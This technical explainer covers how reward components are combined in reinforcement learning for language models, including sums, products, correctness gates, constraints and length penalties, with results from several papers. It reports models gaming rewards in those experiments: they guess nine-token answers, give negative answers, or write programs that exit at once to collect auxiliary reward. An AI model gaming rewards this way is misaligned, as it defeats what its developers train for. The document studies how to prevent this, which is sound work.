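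*Right in the Right Way* multiplies a correctness check by a discriminator's style score. It presents a similar formula but averages the style score over all the model's outputs. The two formulas agree only if the covariance between correctness and style score is zero. Suppose half the answers are correct, with an average style score of 0.4, and the wrong answers average 0.8. The overall average is 0.6, so the paper's formula gives 0.30, but the true average reward is 0.20. The paper's figure is too high because it includes the style scores of wrong answers, which multiplying is meant to exclude from the reward.

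### How multiplying changes the incentive

When rewards are multiplied, the marginal value of each component is the product of all the others. With two components, correctness and style, raising style by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward if correctness is 0.9, 0.01 if correctness is 0.1, and nothing if correctness is 0. A weighted sum adds the same amount whatever the correctness, which is 0.05 if each weight is 0.5.

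The previous section used a simple model to show that a weighted sum can make the first updates improve format faster than correctness. The same model gives a different result for a product. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates on two independent components, each controlled by its own log-odds. Average reward is then *J* = *p*₁*p*₂, and its slope with respect to each log-odds is

*J*(1 − *p*₁) for the first component and *J*(1 − *p*₂) for the second

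so the component that fails more often improves faster. With correctness at 1% and format at 40%, *J* is 0.004, and the slopes are about 0.0040 for correctness and 0.0024 for format.

Multiplying the rewards makes both slopes small. The slope for correctness is 40% of what it would be if the reward were correctness alone, because 60% of the model's few correct answers score zero for lacking the required format. At that joint success rate, about 97% of groups of eight responses would contain only zero scores, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO.

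### Why a graded product still trades off

When correctness is pass/fail, a wrong answer earns zero regardless of style, but when correctness is graded, better style can make up for some loss of correctness. Suppose correctness is the share of tests that a program passes. A program that passes 90% of them and has a style score of 0.6 earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A program that passes only 60% and has perfect style earns 0.60, so the worse program gets the higher reward. The trade-off is proportional, so cutting correctness by a third leaves the reward unchanged if the style score rises by half.

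The correctness gate c(1 + s)/2 ranks these two programs the other way, with 0.72 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Perfect style can only double the reward, but when programs get partial credit for correctness, style can still make up for some failed tests. A program with a style score of 0 that passes 90% of its tests earns 0.45, while one with a style score of 1 that passes half of them earns 0.50. In Li and colleagues' general form, c(1 + λs)/(1 + λ), style can multiply the reward by at most 1 + λ. If λ is 0.1, a program with perfect style can outscore one with no style only if it passes more than about 91% as many tests.

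Ordinary weights can't fix the ranking. Doubling the correctness score doubles every product, so the responses stay in the same order, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the change of scale. *Right in the Right Way* counts it as an advantage that a product needs no weighting coefficient. But a developer who wants correctness to count for more has to use an exponent. Squaring correctness gives the two programs 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49 and 0.36 × 1.0 = 0.36, which restores the intended order, as would any exponent above about 1.26. If correctness is pass/fail, an exponent on it has no effect, since raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it.

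### Shifting a scale, and multiplying negative scores

Adding a constant to one component of a product can reorder the responses, whereas in a sum it raises every response's reward by the same amount and leaves comparisons within a group unchanged. The correctness gate is the plain product with 1 added to style and the result halved, and adding the 1 moved the better program from second place to first.

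The same shift can do harm when nobody intends it, because a product withholds the whole reward from a failed answer only if failure scores exactly zero. Suppose a judge grades correctness and style from 1 to 5, and the developer multiplies the raw grades. An answer graded 1 for correctness and 5 for style scores 1 × 5 = 5, while an answer graded 2 on both scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the developer first subtracts 1 from each grade, so that the lowest grade becomes 0, the first answer scores 0 × 4 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 = 1.

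A product can fail to measure joint success when scores are negative. Some reward functions use −1 for failure and +1 for success. If two such scores are multiplied, a response that fails on both components earns (−1) × (−1) = +1, the same as a response that succeeds on both, while a response with one success earns −1. With more components, any even number of failures also gives a product of +1.

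A negative factor can also make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. *Right in the Right Way* compares four ways of turning its discriminator's probability *D* into a reward. One of them, log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), is negative whenever the discriminator rates a response as more likely to come from the model than from a person. At *D* = 0.3 it is −0.85, so a correct answer would earn −0.85 and a wrong one 0. Two of the other three transformations are positive but have no upper limit. The paper uses *D* itself, which always lies between 0 and 1.

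Sometimes developers want a factor that never reaches zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, labels the steps in a model's reasoning and multiplies several penalty factors of the form 1 − λ*r*, where *r* is the share of steps with a particular fault and λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, a response in which every step has the fault keeps half its reward. The method keeps each factor above zero so that no single category of fault can wipe out the reward. The product therefore penalizes faults but no longer measures joint success.

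### When the checks make mistakes

Errors in the checks also compound. Suppose each of ten checks is correct 95% of the time, with independent errors. Under a strict AND, a response that meets all ten criteria then gets full marks only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The other 40% of the time it gets zero, the same reward as a response that fails every criterion.

A strict AND is much better at rejecting bad responses. A response that fails one criterion gets full marks only if that criterion's check wrongly passes it and the other nine checks correctly pass it, which happens about 3% of the time. An equal-weight sum gives the perfect response 0.95 on average and the flawed one 0.86. The strict AND therefore separates them more sharply on average, but its score for any one good response is less reliable, and GRPO learns from only a handful of such scores at a time.

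The calculation assumes that errors occur in both directions. A lenient judge will inflate joint success. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with programs that checked the same instructions exactly. On prompts with five instructions, the programs found that models followed all of them 57% of the time, while the judge's figure was 82%. With a longer list of instructions, the figures were 21% for the programs and 66% for the judge. A model trained on a strict AND of that judge's verdicts would earn full reward for many responses that broke an instruction.

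### Logarithms, geometric means and the minimum

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum: log(c × s) = log c + log s. Adding log-scores therefore ranks single responses exactly as multiplying the scores does. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (Cohen, Simmons and Smith, 2010) uses the same correspondence to generalise logical rules. Where a rule in ordinary logic requires two conditions to hold together, the framework adds their values if they are costs and multiplies them if they are probabilities.

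The weighted sum w₁ log c + w₂ log s is the logarithm of c^w₁ × s^w₂, so the exponents discussed above are weights on a logarithmic scale. If the weights add up to 1, c^w₁ × s^w₂ is the weighted geometric mean of c and s. The plain geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product, so for a fixed *n* it gives the same ranking as the product.

The rankings agree only for single responses. Training uses averages, and taking logarithms changes them. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one failed pass/fail check would make the average meaningless. Turney and colleagues had to add 0.00001 to each of their scores before taking logarithms.

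Adding a small constant avoids the infinity but still gives near-failures a very large influence. In a GRPO group of four responses whose products are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.001, using the products as rewards gives advantages of +0.85, +0.57, +0.28 and −1.70. Using their logarithms gives +0.62, +0.58, +0.53 and −1.73. The logarithms penalize the fourth response about as much but hardly distinguish among the three good ones.

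The minimum penalizes imbalance more than the product does, because it depends only on the worst score. The table compares three responses scored on ten criteria.

| Ten scores | Average | Geometric mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nine 1.0, one 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Nine 1.0, one 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gives the first and last responses the same score and ranks the second highest. The product scores the first two equally because many small shortfalls together lower it as much as one large one. The minimum scores the first much higher than the others. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the product is the chance of joint success when the components are independent, and the minimum is the highest that chance can be under any form of dependence. In training, the minimum rewards improvement only in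 the weakest component, while the product rewards improvement in any component as long as the others are above zero.

The United Nations' Human Development Index combines measures of health, education and income for each country. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three. The *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) explains that UNDP switched to the geometric mean to limit how much a high score in one dimension could make up for a low score in another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean, 0.70, as a country with 0.7 on all three, but a lower geometric mean, 0.62.

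UNDP also had to choose a minimum for each scale. It used values that represent subsistence, which it called "natural" zeros, and lowered the minimum for life expectancy from 25 years to 20. In a geometric mean, this choice affects the ranking. A country with a life expectancy of 60 scores 2.3 times as much on health as one with 40 if the scale starts at 25, but only twice as much if it starts at 20. Changing the maximum doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every country's score by the same factor.

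The change also shows that a product can lower the scores of those who start far behind. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post for New York University's Development Research Institute, a critic agreed that the old index had allowed too much substitution, but calculated that the new average alone, with the data unchanged, sharply lowered the scores of many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. This is a question of fairness and presentation for an index, though it matters less for a training reward, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group.

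### A logical AND for learned rewards

Scores from learned reward models can't be multiplied directly, because they have no fixed zero and can be negative. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a way to combine them that rewards joint success.

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that people prefer one response to another to be σ(difference in their rewards), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Adding a constant to the rewards of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences between rewards are meaningful. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference response for each prompt and call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability that response *y* is good on property *i* is then σ(rᵢ(y)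 − rᵢ(reference)), and because this is a probability, it can be a factor in a product.

They assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgement on the others. Across responses, helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated. The chance that a response is good on every property is then the product of the separate chances, and the reward is its logarithm:

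u(y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(reference))

The logarithm comes from the training objective. Wang and colleagues maximise the average reward minus a penalty, with strength γ, for moving away from the starting model. In the known solution, the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(u/γ), where *u* is the reward. If γ = 1 and *u* is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property, the exponential cancels the logarithm. The trained model then imitates the starting model's output with the responses that fail on some property filtered out. This reason for using a logarithm applies only when the objective includes the penalty.

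The worked example compares two responses on two properties. Response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each. Response B has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The sum of raw rewards is almost exactly the same for both responses. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so with γ = 1, training with the new method multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1.8.

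Part of that improvement comes from capping each reward. Raw rewards have no upper limit, so going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's relative probability by 10. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01. Adding the two probabilities, without taking logarithms, would also rank A above B, by 1.80 to 1.44. The product and the sum rank the responses differently only in closer cases. If A's chances were 70% on each property, the sum would rank B higher, by 1.44 to 1.40, while the product would still rank A higher, by 0.49 to 0.45.

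Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, using reward models fitted to Anthropic's public comparison data. Their baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model that they had not used in training. The new method won more often than the baseline, and its responses had more balanced scores on the two properties.

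The comparison tests two changes together, the AND and the ceiling on each reward. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues look at cases where the model had moved only a little from its starting point, which left little room for reward hacking, and at best-of-*k* sampling. Best-of-*k* sampling draws up to 191 responses and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. The new method was ahead in both, and they attribute that lead mainly to the AND. When training moved the model further, the weighted sum got worse and the gap grew much larger, which they attribute to the ceiling. These results don't show whether a product works better than a sum of probabilities, because the baseline added raw rewards. The larger reward model also learned from the same comparison data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

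The developer still has to choose a reference for each property, which is equivalent to setting weights. A low reference makes a property easy to satisfy, and training then concentrates on the other. When combining the two properties in reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference near the top quarter of the starting model's responses because the best weighted sum had also favoured helpfulness. The reference also has to suit each prompt. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, using one reference for every prompt did worse than the raw reward.

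## Sum, strict AND and correctness gate compared in one experiment

Li and colleagues compared a sum, a strict AND and a correctness gate on the same models and problems. Their study is a preprint from October 2026 by a team at the University of British Columbia and Amazon, so other groups have had little time to check it. They prove two theorems about a toy version of training and then train five language models.

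### A toy problem with three ways to answer

The toy problem has one prompt and two pass/fail components, such as correctness and brevity. The model can work the problem out, guess, or write something useless that earns nothing. Li and colleagues describe the prompt with two numbers. The compatibility η (eta) is the chance that a response is both right and short, which they assume is the same for working and guessing. The success rate ρ (rho) is the chance that working gives a right but long answer when it doesn't give one that is both right and short.

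| Way of answering | Right and short | Right but long | Short but wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Guessing | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Useless answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so that working gives a right answer 91% of the time and guessing 10%. An equal-weight sum still gives guessing the higher average reward, 0.55 against 0.505. Both strategies satisfy both components 10% of the time and earn the full point. In the remaining cases, guessing always earns half a point, while working earns it only 90% of the time.

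Theorem 1 extends this result to every symmetric rule (one whose result doesn't change when the two components swap places) that gives more for one success than for none, and no less for two than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the model guess every time, whatever mixture of answers it starts from. One simulation began with 45% working, 5% guessing and 50% useless answers. Working became more common at first because it scored higher than the useless answers, but guessing passed 99% after about 10,000 updates.

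This drift counts as reward hacking only if the developer really prefers working. If the developer cares only about correctness, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the developer values the two components with weights w₁ and w₂, it is hacking only when ρw₁ is greater than w₂, so it is not hacking if the developer values a short wrong answer as much as a long right one.

The theorem doesn't cover a strict AND, which gives no reward when only one goal is met. In the toy problem, working and guessing both earn η on average under a strict AND, so whichever is more common at the start wins. The toy problem therefore gives no reason to expect a general drift towards guessing. The drift still occurred in the experiments, because real guesses and real solutions don't have equal chances of being both right and short.

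### Gating on the main component

Li and colleagues' remedy is the correctness gate described earlier, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating. With any number of auxiliary components *s*ₖ and weights λₖ, the reward for a main component *c* becomes

c × (1 + Σₖ λₖsₖ) ÷ (1 + Σₖ λₖ)

With one auxiliary component and λ = 1, the gate cuts the average reward for guessing in the toy problem from 0.55 to 0.10 and leaves the reward for working at 0.505.

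Under this reward, GRPO's average update makes the model work the problem out every time, from any starting mixture and for any positive λ, if η is below 1 and ρ is above zero (Theorem 2). The proof uses the fact that a short wrong answer now earns the lowest possible reward, so it can't score above its group's average and its advantage can't be positive. In the simulation, the model worked the problem out more than 99% of the time after 395 updates.

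Both theorems describe where training ends up, however long that takes. When working rarely succeeds and the two components are highly compatible, the gate barely distinguishes working from guessing. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 0.95, one simulation needed 1.2 million updates, whereas Li and colleagues trained their language models for 500 steps. The theorems also assume pass/fail scores and ignore randomness in which responses the model samples.

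### Choosing the component to trust

A gate needs a main component, and Li and colleagues propose a way to choose it without knowing what each component measures. They train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model. The component whose copy moved least becomes the main component, which they call the anchor. They then discard the copies and train the starting model on the gated reward.

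To measure how far each trained copy moved from the starting model, they let it write responses to 256 new prompts. They then average, over all tokens, the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the copy to its probability under the starting model. This is a reverse KL divergence per token. It is large when the copy writes things the starting model would almost never write, such as the same number in answer to every question.

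Measuring divergence on the starting model's text would miss this. If 5% of a copy's responses are of some new kind, the divergence measured that way can't exceed −log 0.95, or about 0.05, however strange the new responses are. In an illustration using bell curves, with the new responses six standard deviations from the old ones, the divergence was 0.05 when measured on the starting model's text and 0.70 when measured on the copy's.

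On the two smaller Qwen models, training on the auxiliary component moved the copy 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, so the method selected correctness in every setting. The measure computed on the starting model's text would have selected brevity for the 4-billion-parameter model.

But the component that changes the model least may not be the one that matters most. Suppose one component checks that the answer is in English, and every response already is. Training on it alone produces no updates, so the method would choose it as the anchor. Every response would then pass the gate, and the reward would be a weighted sum of the other components. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a component that changes the model little isn't guaranteed to match what the developer wants. They also assume that one component deserves priority, and leave cases with several main goals to future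 work. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can choose the gate by hand.

### Four settings

The main component was always correctness, meaning a matching final answer in mathematics or a program that passed every test. Li and colleagues paired it with four auxiliary components.

| Setting | Task | Auxiliary component | Can a correct response earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Mathematics | Under 200 tokens | Yes |
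| Negative | Mathematics | Final answer below zero | Only on about 5% of problems |
| Fast | Programs | Under 60 milliseconds of computing time | Yes |
| No-op | Programs | Under 3 milliseconds | No |

They built all four settings for the study. A developer might want short answers or fast programs, though perhaps not with such sharp cut-offs. Nobody would deliberately reward a negative answer or a program that exits immediately. Those two settings imitate a grader bug and test whether a rule still protects correctness when one of its components is worthless.

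The main comparison used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues trained the mathematics models on hard problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response, and tested them on 1,498 other problems. They report pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts, and estimate its noise at about 0.02.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief: pass@4 | 1.7B, brief: average tokens | 1.7B, brief: right and short | 1.7B, negative: pass@4 | 4B, brief: pass@4 | 4B, negative: pass@4 |
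|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.6% | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 15.4% | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal-weight sum, Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 29 | 14.4% | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Equal-weight sum, MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 13.7% | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
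| Lagrangian constraint | 0.140 | 9 | 12.7% | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Strict AND | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Correctness gate | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

In the brief setting, the sum and the strict AND both produced models that wrote only an answer, about nine tokens long, and gave almost the same guess every time. The strict AND model was right 12.5% of the time with one attempt and 14.2% with four, while the model trained on correctness alone went from 31.0% to 48.1%.

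The gate kept most of the accuracy and cut the average length by a third at 1.7B and by 44% at 4B, but pass@4 fell by about 3 points on the smaller model and 5 on the larger. The gate also did not prevent short wrong answers, which made up 7% of the 1.7B model's responses after training on correctness alone and 39% after training with the gate. The gate neither rewards nor penalizes brevity in a wrong answer, but the model seems to have learned to write less on problems it could solve and then done the same on problems it couldn't. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

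### Why the strict AND led to guessing

Li and colleagues report that a strict AND didn't prevent guessing, even though it gives no reward to a short wrong answer. They don't isolate the cause, but their measurements suggest one. Multiplying out the held-out results for the 1.7B model in the brief setting gives the average reward that three of the trained models would earn under each rule.

| Rule | Guessing model (trained on strict AND) | Model trained on correctness alone | Model trained with the gate |
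|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Strict AND | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.164 |
| Correctness gate | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Guessing earns the most under the equal-weight sum, so training led to the behavior with the highest reward. Under the strict AND, guessing earns almost three times as much as the model trained on correctness, because a bare guess is always short and sometimes right, while most of that model's right answers are too long to be rewarded.

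But a model can earn more under the strict AND than it does by guessing. The gate-trained model, which never trained on that rule, would earn 0.164 under it, compared with 0.125 for the model that did. The strict AND model got stuck, probably because of what happened early in training. Before training, 6.8% of the 1.7B model's answers were right, and only 0.6% were both right and short. A strict AND gives long right answers the same zero as wrong ones, so the model learns nothing from them. Every update favours a short response, and the shortest is a guess. To do better, the model would have to find short solutions that still work through the problem, but it rarely tries any once it answers in nine tokens.

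The correctness gate avoids the trap because a long correct answer still earns half a point, so the model can first learn to solve the problems and then learn to shorten its solutions.

The token limit probably made guessing more attractive. The untrained models averaged 479 and 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many responses must have been cut off before reaching an answer. That helps explain why a guess was right nearly twice as often as a single attempt by the untrained 1.7B model, and about four times as often as one by the untrained 4B model.

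A rule called an AND can act like a sum when scores are pass/fail. Li and colleagues also tested the sum of log-probabilities that Wang and colleagues derived for learned rewards. Each component contributes about −0.13 for a pass and −2.13 for a failure, so the total depends only on the number of passes and rises by 2 with each one. GRPO's standardisation makes this identical to an equal-weight sum, and the model collapsed in the same way. Li and colleagues also trained without the penalty that Wang and colleagues' derivation depends on.

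### Smaller weights

Under a sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1, guessing earns less on average than solving the problem, as the table above shows. The 1.7B model still ended up giving short responses 99.6% of the time, with a pass@4 of 0.202. The lower average reward for guessing did not prevent this because GRPO cancels the weight in groups with no right answer, as an earlier section derived. At the untrained model's accuracy, more than half of all groups of eight would have no right answer.

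In the toy problem, the safe auxiliary weight depends on difficulty. When no response can satisfy both components (η = 0) and working succeeds 90% of the time, any auxiliary weight below the correctness weight is safe under GRPO. At 50%, the auxiliary weight must stay below 0.52 of the correctness weight if the model starts out mostly working, and below 0.29 if it starts out mostly guessing. When working succeeds 20% of the time or less, training favors guessing even if the auxiliary weight is a thousandth of the correctness weight.

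Li and colleagues also swept the auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model in the negative setting. Lower weights delayed the change, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy, compared with 31% under the gate. On the 4B model in the same setting, the sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 worked. Its pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 of correctness alone, and only 4% of its answers were negative. The same weights failed on that model in the brief setting, so a weight tuned on one model or task may fail on another.

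In the toy problem, Dr.GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, favours working whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the correctness weight is below ρ. A ratio of one to nine would then be safe on any prompt where ρ is above about 0.11. Li and colleagues ran Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, so their results don't show whether a small auxiliary weight would also have been safe without the division.

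The experiment also included another common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a small penalty, the 1.7B model still collapsed to guessing in the brief setting. With a penalty 100 times as large, it stayed close to the starting model and learned almost nothing, as its accuracy rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%.

### When the auxiliary component is a loophole

In the negative setting, the correctness gate matched training on correctness alone at both model sizes. Strict AND reached a pass@4 of 0.387 on the 1.7B model, which rarely gave negative answers, but only 0.051 on the 4B model, which gave them 76% of the time.

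A strict AND works poorly here because it rewards an answer only if it is both right and negative. On about 95% of the problems the right answer isn't negative, so every response earns zero and those problems produce no update. On the 1.7B model this acted like training on correctness with a twentieth of the problems. On the remaining problems, a negative guess has some chance of earning full reward, and training on the other 95% does nothing to discourage such guesses. That could explain the 4B model's collapse, although Li and colleagues didn't test it.

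Li and colleagues did not test strict AND on code. They compared correctness alone, the equal-weight sum with three versions of the advantage, and the gate. The test set had 185 problems, so small differences mean little.

| Training reward | 1.7B, fast | 1.7B, no-op | 4B, fast | 4B, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
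| Equal-weight sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Correctness gate | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

In the no-op setting, the 1.7B model trained with the sum never solved a problem, and 98% of its programs exited within 3 milliseconds. In the fast setting, training with the correctness gate shortened the average running time from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the 1.7B model and from 486 to 434 milliseconds for the 4B model, with no clear loss of accuracy.

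The sum produced programs that were both correct and faster than the human reference solution nearly as often as the gate did. On the 4B model, the rate was 20.1% for the sum, 21.5% for the gate and 16.4% for correctness alone. The sum's loss of accuracy came from problems the model no longer solved at any speed.

### Larger models and easier problems

Li and colleagues repeated the mathematics settings on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The negative setting gave the same result on the Llama models. The sum left pass@4 at about 0.08 on both. Strict AND reached 0.083 on the smaller model and 0.235 on the larger one, and the gate reached about 0.935, similar to training on correctness alone.

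The brief setting gave different results on Llama. These models trained on problems they could already solve about half the time, with a limit of 1,024 tokens and a brevity threshold of 128. Strict AND produced short but real reasoning on both models, not guessing, and kept single-attempt accuracy between 55% and 62%. The equal-weight sum collapsed on the 3B model but not on the 8B model. The gate reached 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone, so every rule that shortened answers also lowered accuracy. This fits the explanation above, since a model that often solves problems from the start can find short, correct answers without guessing.

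With a large model, the sum can also seem to work for a long time before it fails. On Qwen3-30B-A3B in the negative setting, it kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the gate. In the brief setting, with a 4,096-token limit, the sum collapsed early to nine-token answers, recovered, and kept oscillating. It finished at 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for the gate and 70.8% for correctness alone.

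When a model can hardly solve the problems, a collapse can also have little effect on accuracy, so the average length of its answers is a better warning sign. Li and colleagues trained the 3B Llama model on the harder problems, and it reached only 20.1% accuracy when rewarded for correctness alone. With the summed reward, its answers shrank to about eight tokens, but its accuracy was still 17.2%, barely below the 17.9% it reached with the gate.

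Li and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen models, 1.7B and 4B, with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. Adding the three rewards left both models below 2% accuracy. The gate, which counted the other two rewards only when the answer was correct, reached 25.5% at 1.7B and 45.2% at 4B, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% for correctness alone. Negative answers were as rare with the gate as with correctness-only training.

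### Constraints as an alternative to gates

Constrained training is another way to protect reward components. The developer picks one component to maximise and sets a minimum for each of the others. The algorithm gives each minimum a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the model misses the minimum and falls while the model meets it.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used this method to keep a dialogue model from over-optimizing its reward scores. They trained GPT-2 on two scores and found that an independent quality measure rose with each score up to a point and then fell. They used these turning points as thresholds, so that the multipliers would stop pushing each score up once it reached its threshold.

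Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied constraints to harm. They trained one network to score helpfulness and another to score the harm in a response, called its cost, and they report that human evaluators found their 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and less harmful afterwards. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes their objective as

average of [reward − λ(cost − d)]

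where *d* is the permitted average cost and λ is the multiplier. The training raises or lowers λ as it goes.

A constraint of this kind applies to the average over many responses. Nine harmless responses can offset a harmful one if the average stays below *d*, whereas a gate withholds reward from the harmful response itself. At any moment the reward is also a weighted sum, so GRPO can cancel the multiplier as it cancels other weights. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) finds that this happens on harmful prompts, and removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that the multiplier takes effect.

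Li and colleagues' Lagrangian run constrained the auxiliary component. It required at least half of all responses to be short, or negative, and updated the multiplier ν after each batch:

ν ← max(0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of responses that earned the auxiliary reward))

The multiplier started at 0.5. Once every response was short, it fell by 0.025 per step and reached zero in about 20 steps, after which the model trained on correctness alone. But the 1.7B model still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.140, the same as before training. A model that has collapsed into guessing may not recover when the incentive for short responses disappears, since it no longer writes the worked solutions that a correctness reward could reinforce. In the brief setting on Llama, the same constraint kept accuracy above 60% on both models, about as well as the gate did.

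A cautious developer would constrain correctness, which this run doesn't test. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) did so on the GSM8K school maths problems. It maximised brevity and set thresholds for correctness, format and whole-number answers. Each component was standardised separately before the multipliers were applied, so that changing one multiplier wouldn't distort the others.

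| Qwen2.5 model | GDPO: correct | GDPO: average length | Constraint on correctness: correct | Constraint on correctness: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3B | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7B | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

The constraint helped accuracy at every size, and at 7B it did so by letting answers grow twice as long. When Girgis and colleagues combined the rewards before standardising them, the 7B model reached only 73.1%, so the constraint needed the separate scaling to work. Separate scaling with fixed multipliers isn't enough either, because it settles on whatever tradeoff the weights imply and can't enforce a threshold (*Faithful GRPO*, 2026). Girgis and colleagues didn't run a correctness gate or report training on correctness alone, so their results don't show whether a constraint works better than a gate on these problems.

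Their driving experiment does include a gate. They trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path and scored each plan by multiplying four pass/fail safety checks by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. Before this training, the model scored 0.651 on the main set of hard scenes. Using the gated score itself as the GRPO reward lowered the result to 0.612. Fixed-weight sums gave between 0.445 and 0.623, and constraints on three of the checks raised the score to 0.774. The gated reward therefore did better than most of the sums but worse than the constraints, even though it was the same measure used to score the plans. It also set the whole reward to zero if a plan failed any of the four checks, which makes it closer to a strict AND over the safety checks than to a gate on a single main component.

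## Penalising length by multiplying instead of subtracting

In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiment, brevity was a pass/fail test, and adding its reward to the correctness reward taught models to guess. Most length rewards are graded, so longer answers lose more. Developers want them because reinforcement learning often makes models wordier. For example, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on a learned reward model's scores. Its average answer to chat prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. They attribute this to the reward model's bias towards long answers. In mathematics, they say, models write longer answers because extra reasoning makes a right answer slightly more likely.

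### Subtracting a penalty

The common remedy is to change the reward to R + λS, where R is the task reward, S is a length score that falls as the answer grows, and λ is the weight on S. Subtracting a penalty is the same as adding a negative S.

DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system, sets a fixed length limit with a buffer below it. S is 0 until the buffer begins, falls in a straight line to −1 at the limit, and stays there. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, an answer of 6,000 tokens gets no penalty and one of 7,000 gets half the full penalty. Right and wrong answers of the same length get the same penalty.

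Kimi k1.5's rule compares each answer with the others in its group:

S = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

The shortest correct answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. For wrong answers the rule caps S at zero, so being short earns no bonus but can still avoid a penalty. For example, four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens score 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, and GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +0.58 for the three shorter answers and −1.73 for the longest. The weight λ cancels, as the format bonus did earlier, so the model learns to shorten its wrong answers however small the penalty is.

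DAPO's rule leaves less room for this, because an answer already below the buffer gains nothing by getting shorter. That helps only if the buffer starts above the length a correct solution needs. The 200-token threshold in Li, Woo and colleagues' experiment was shorter than most correct solutions.

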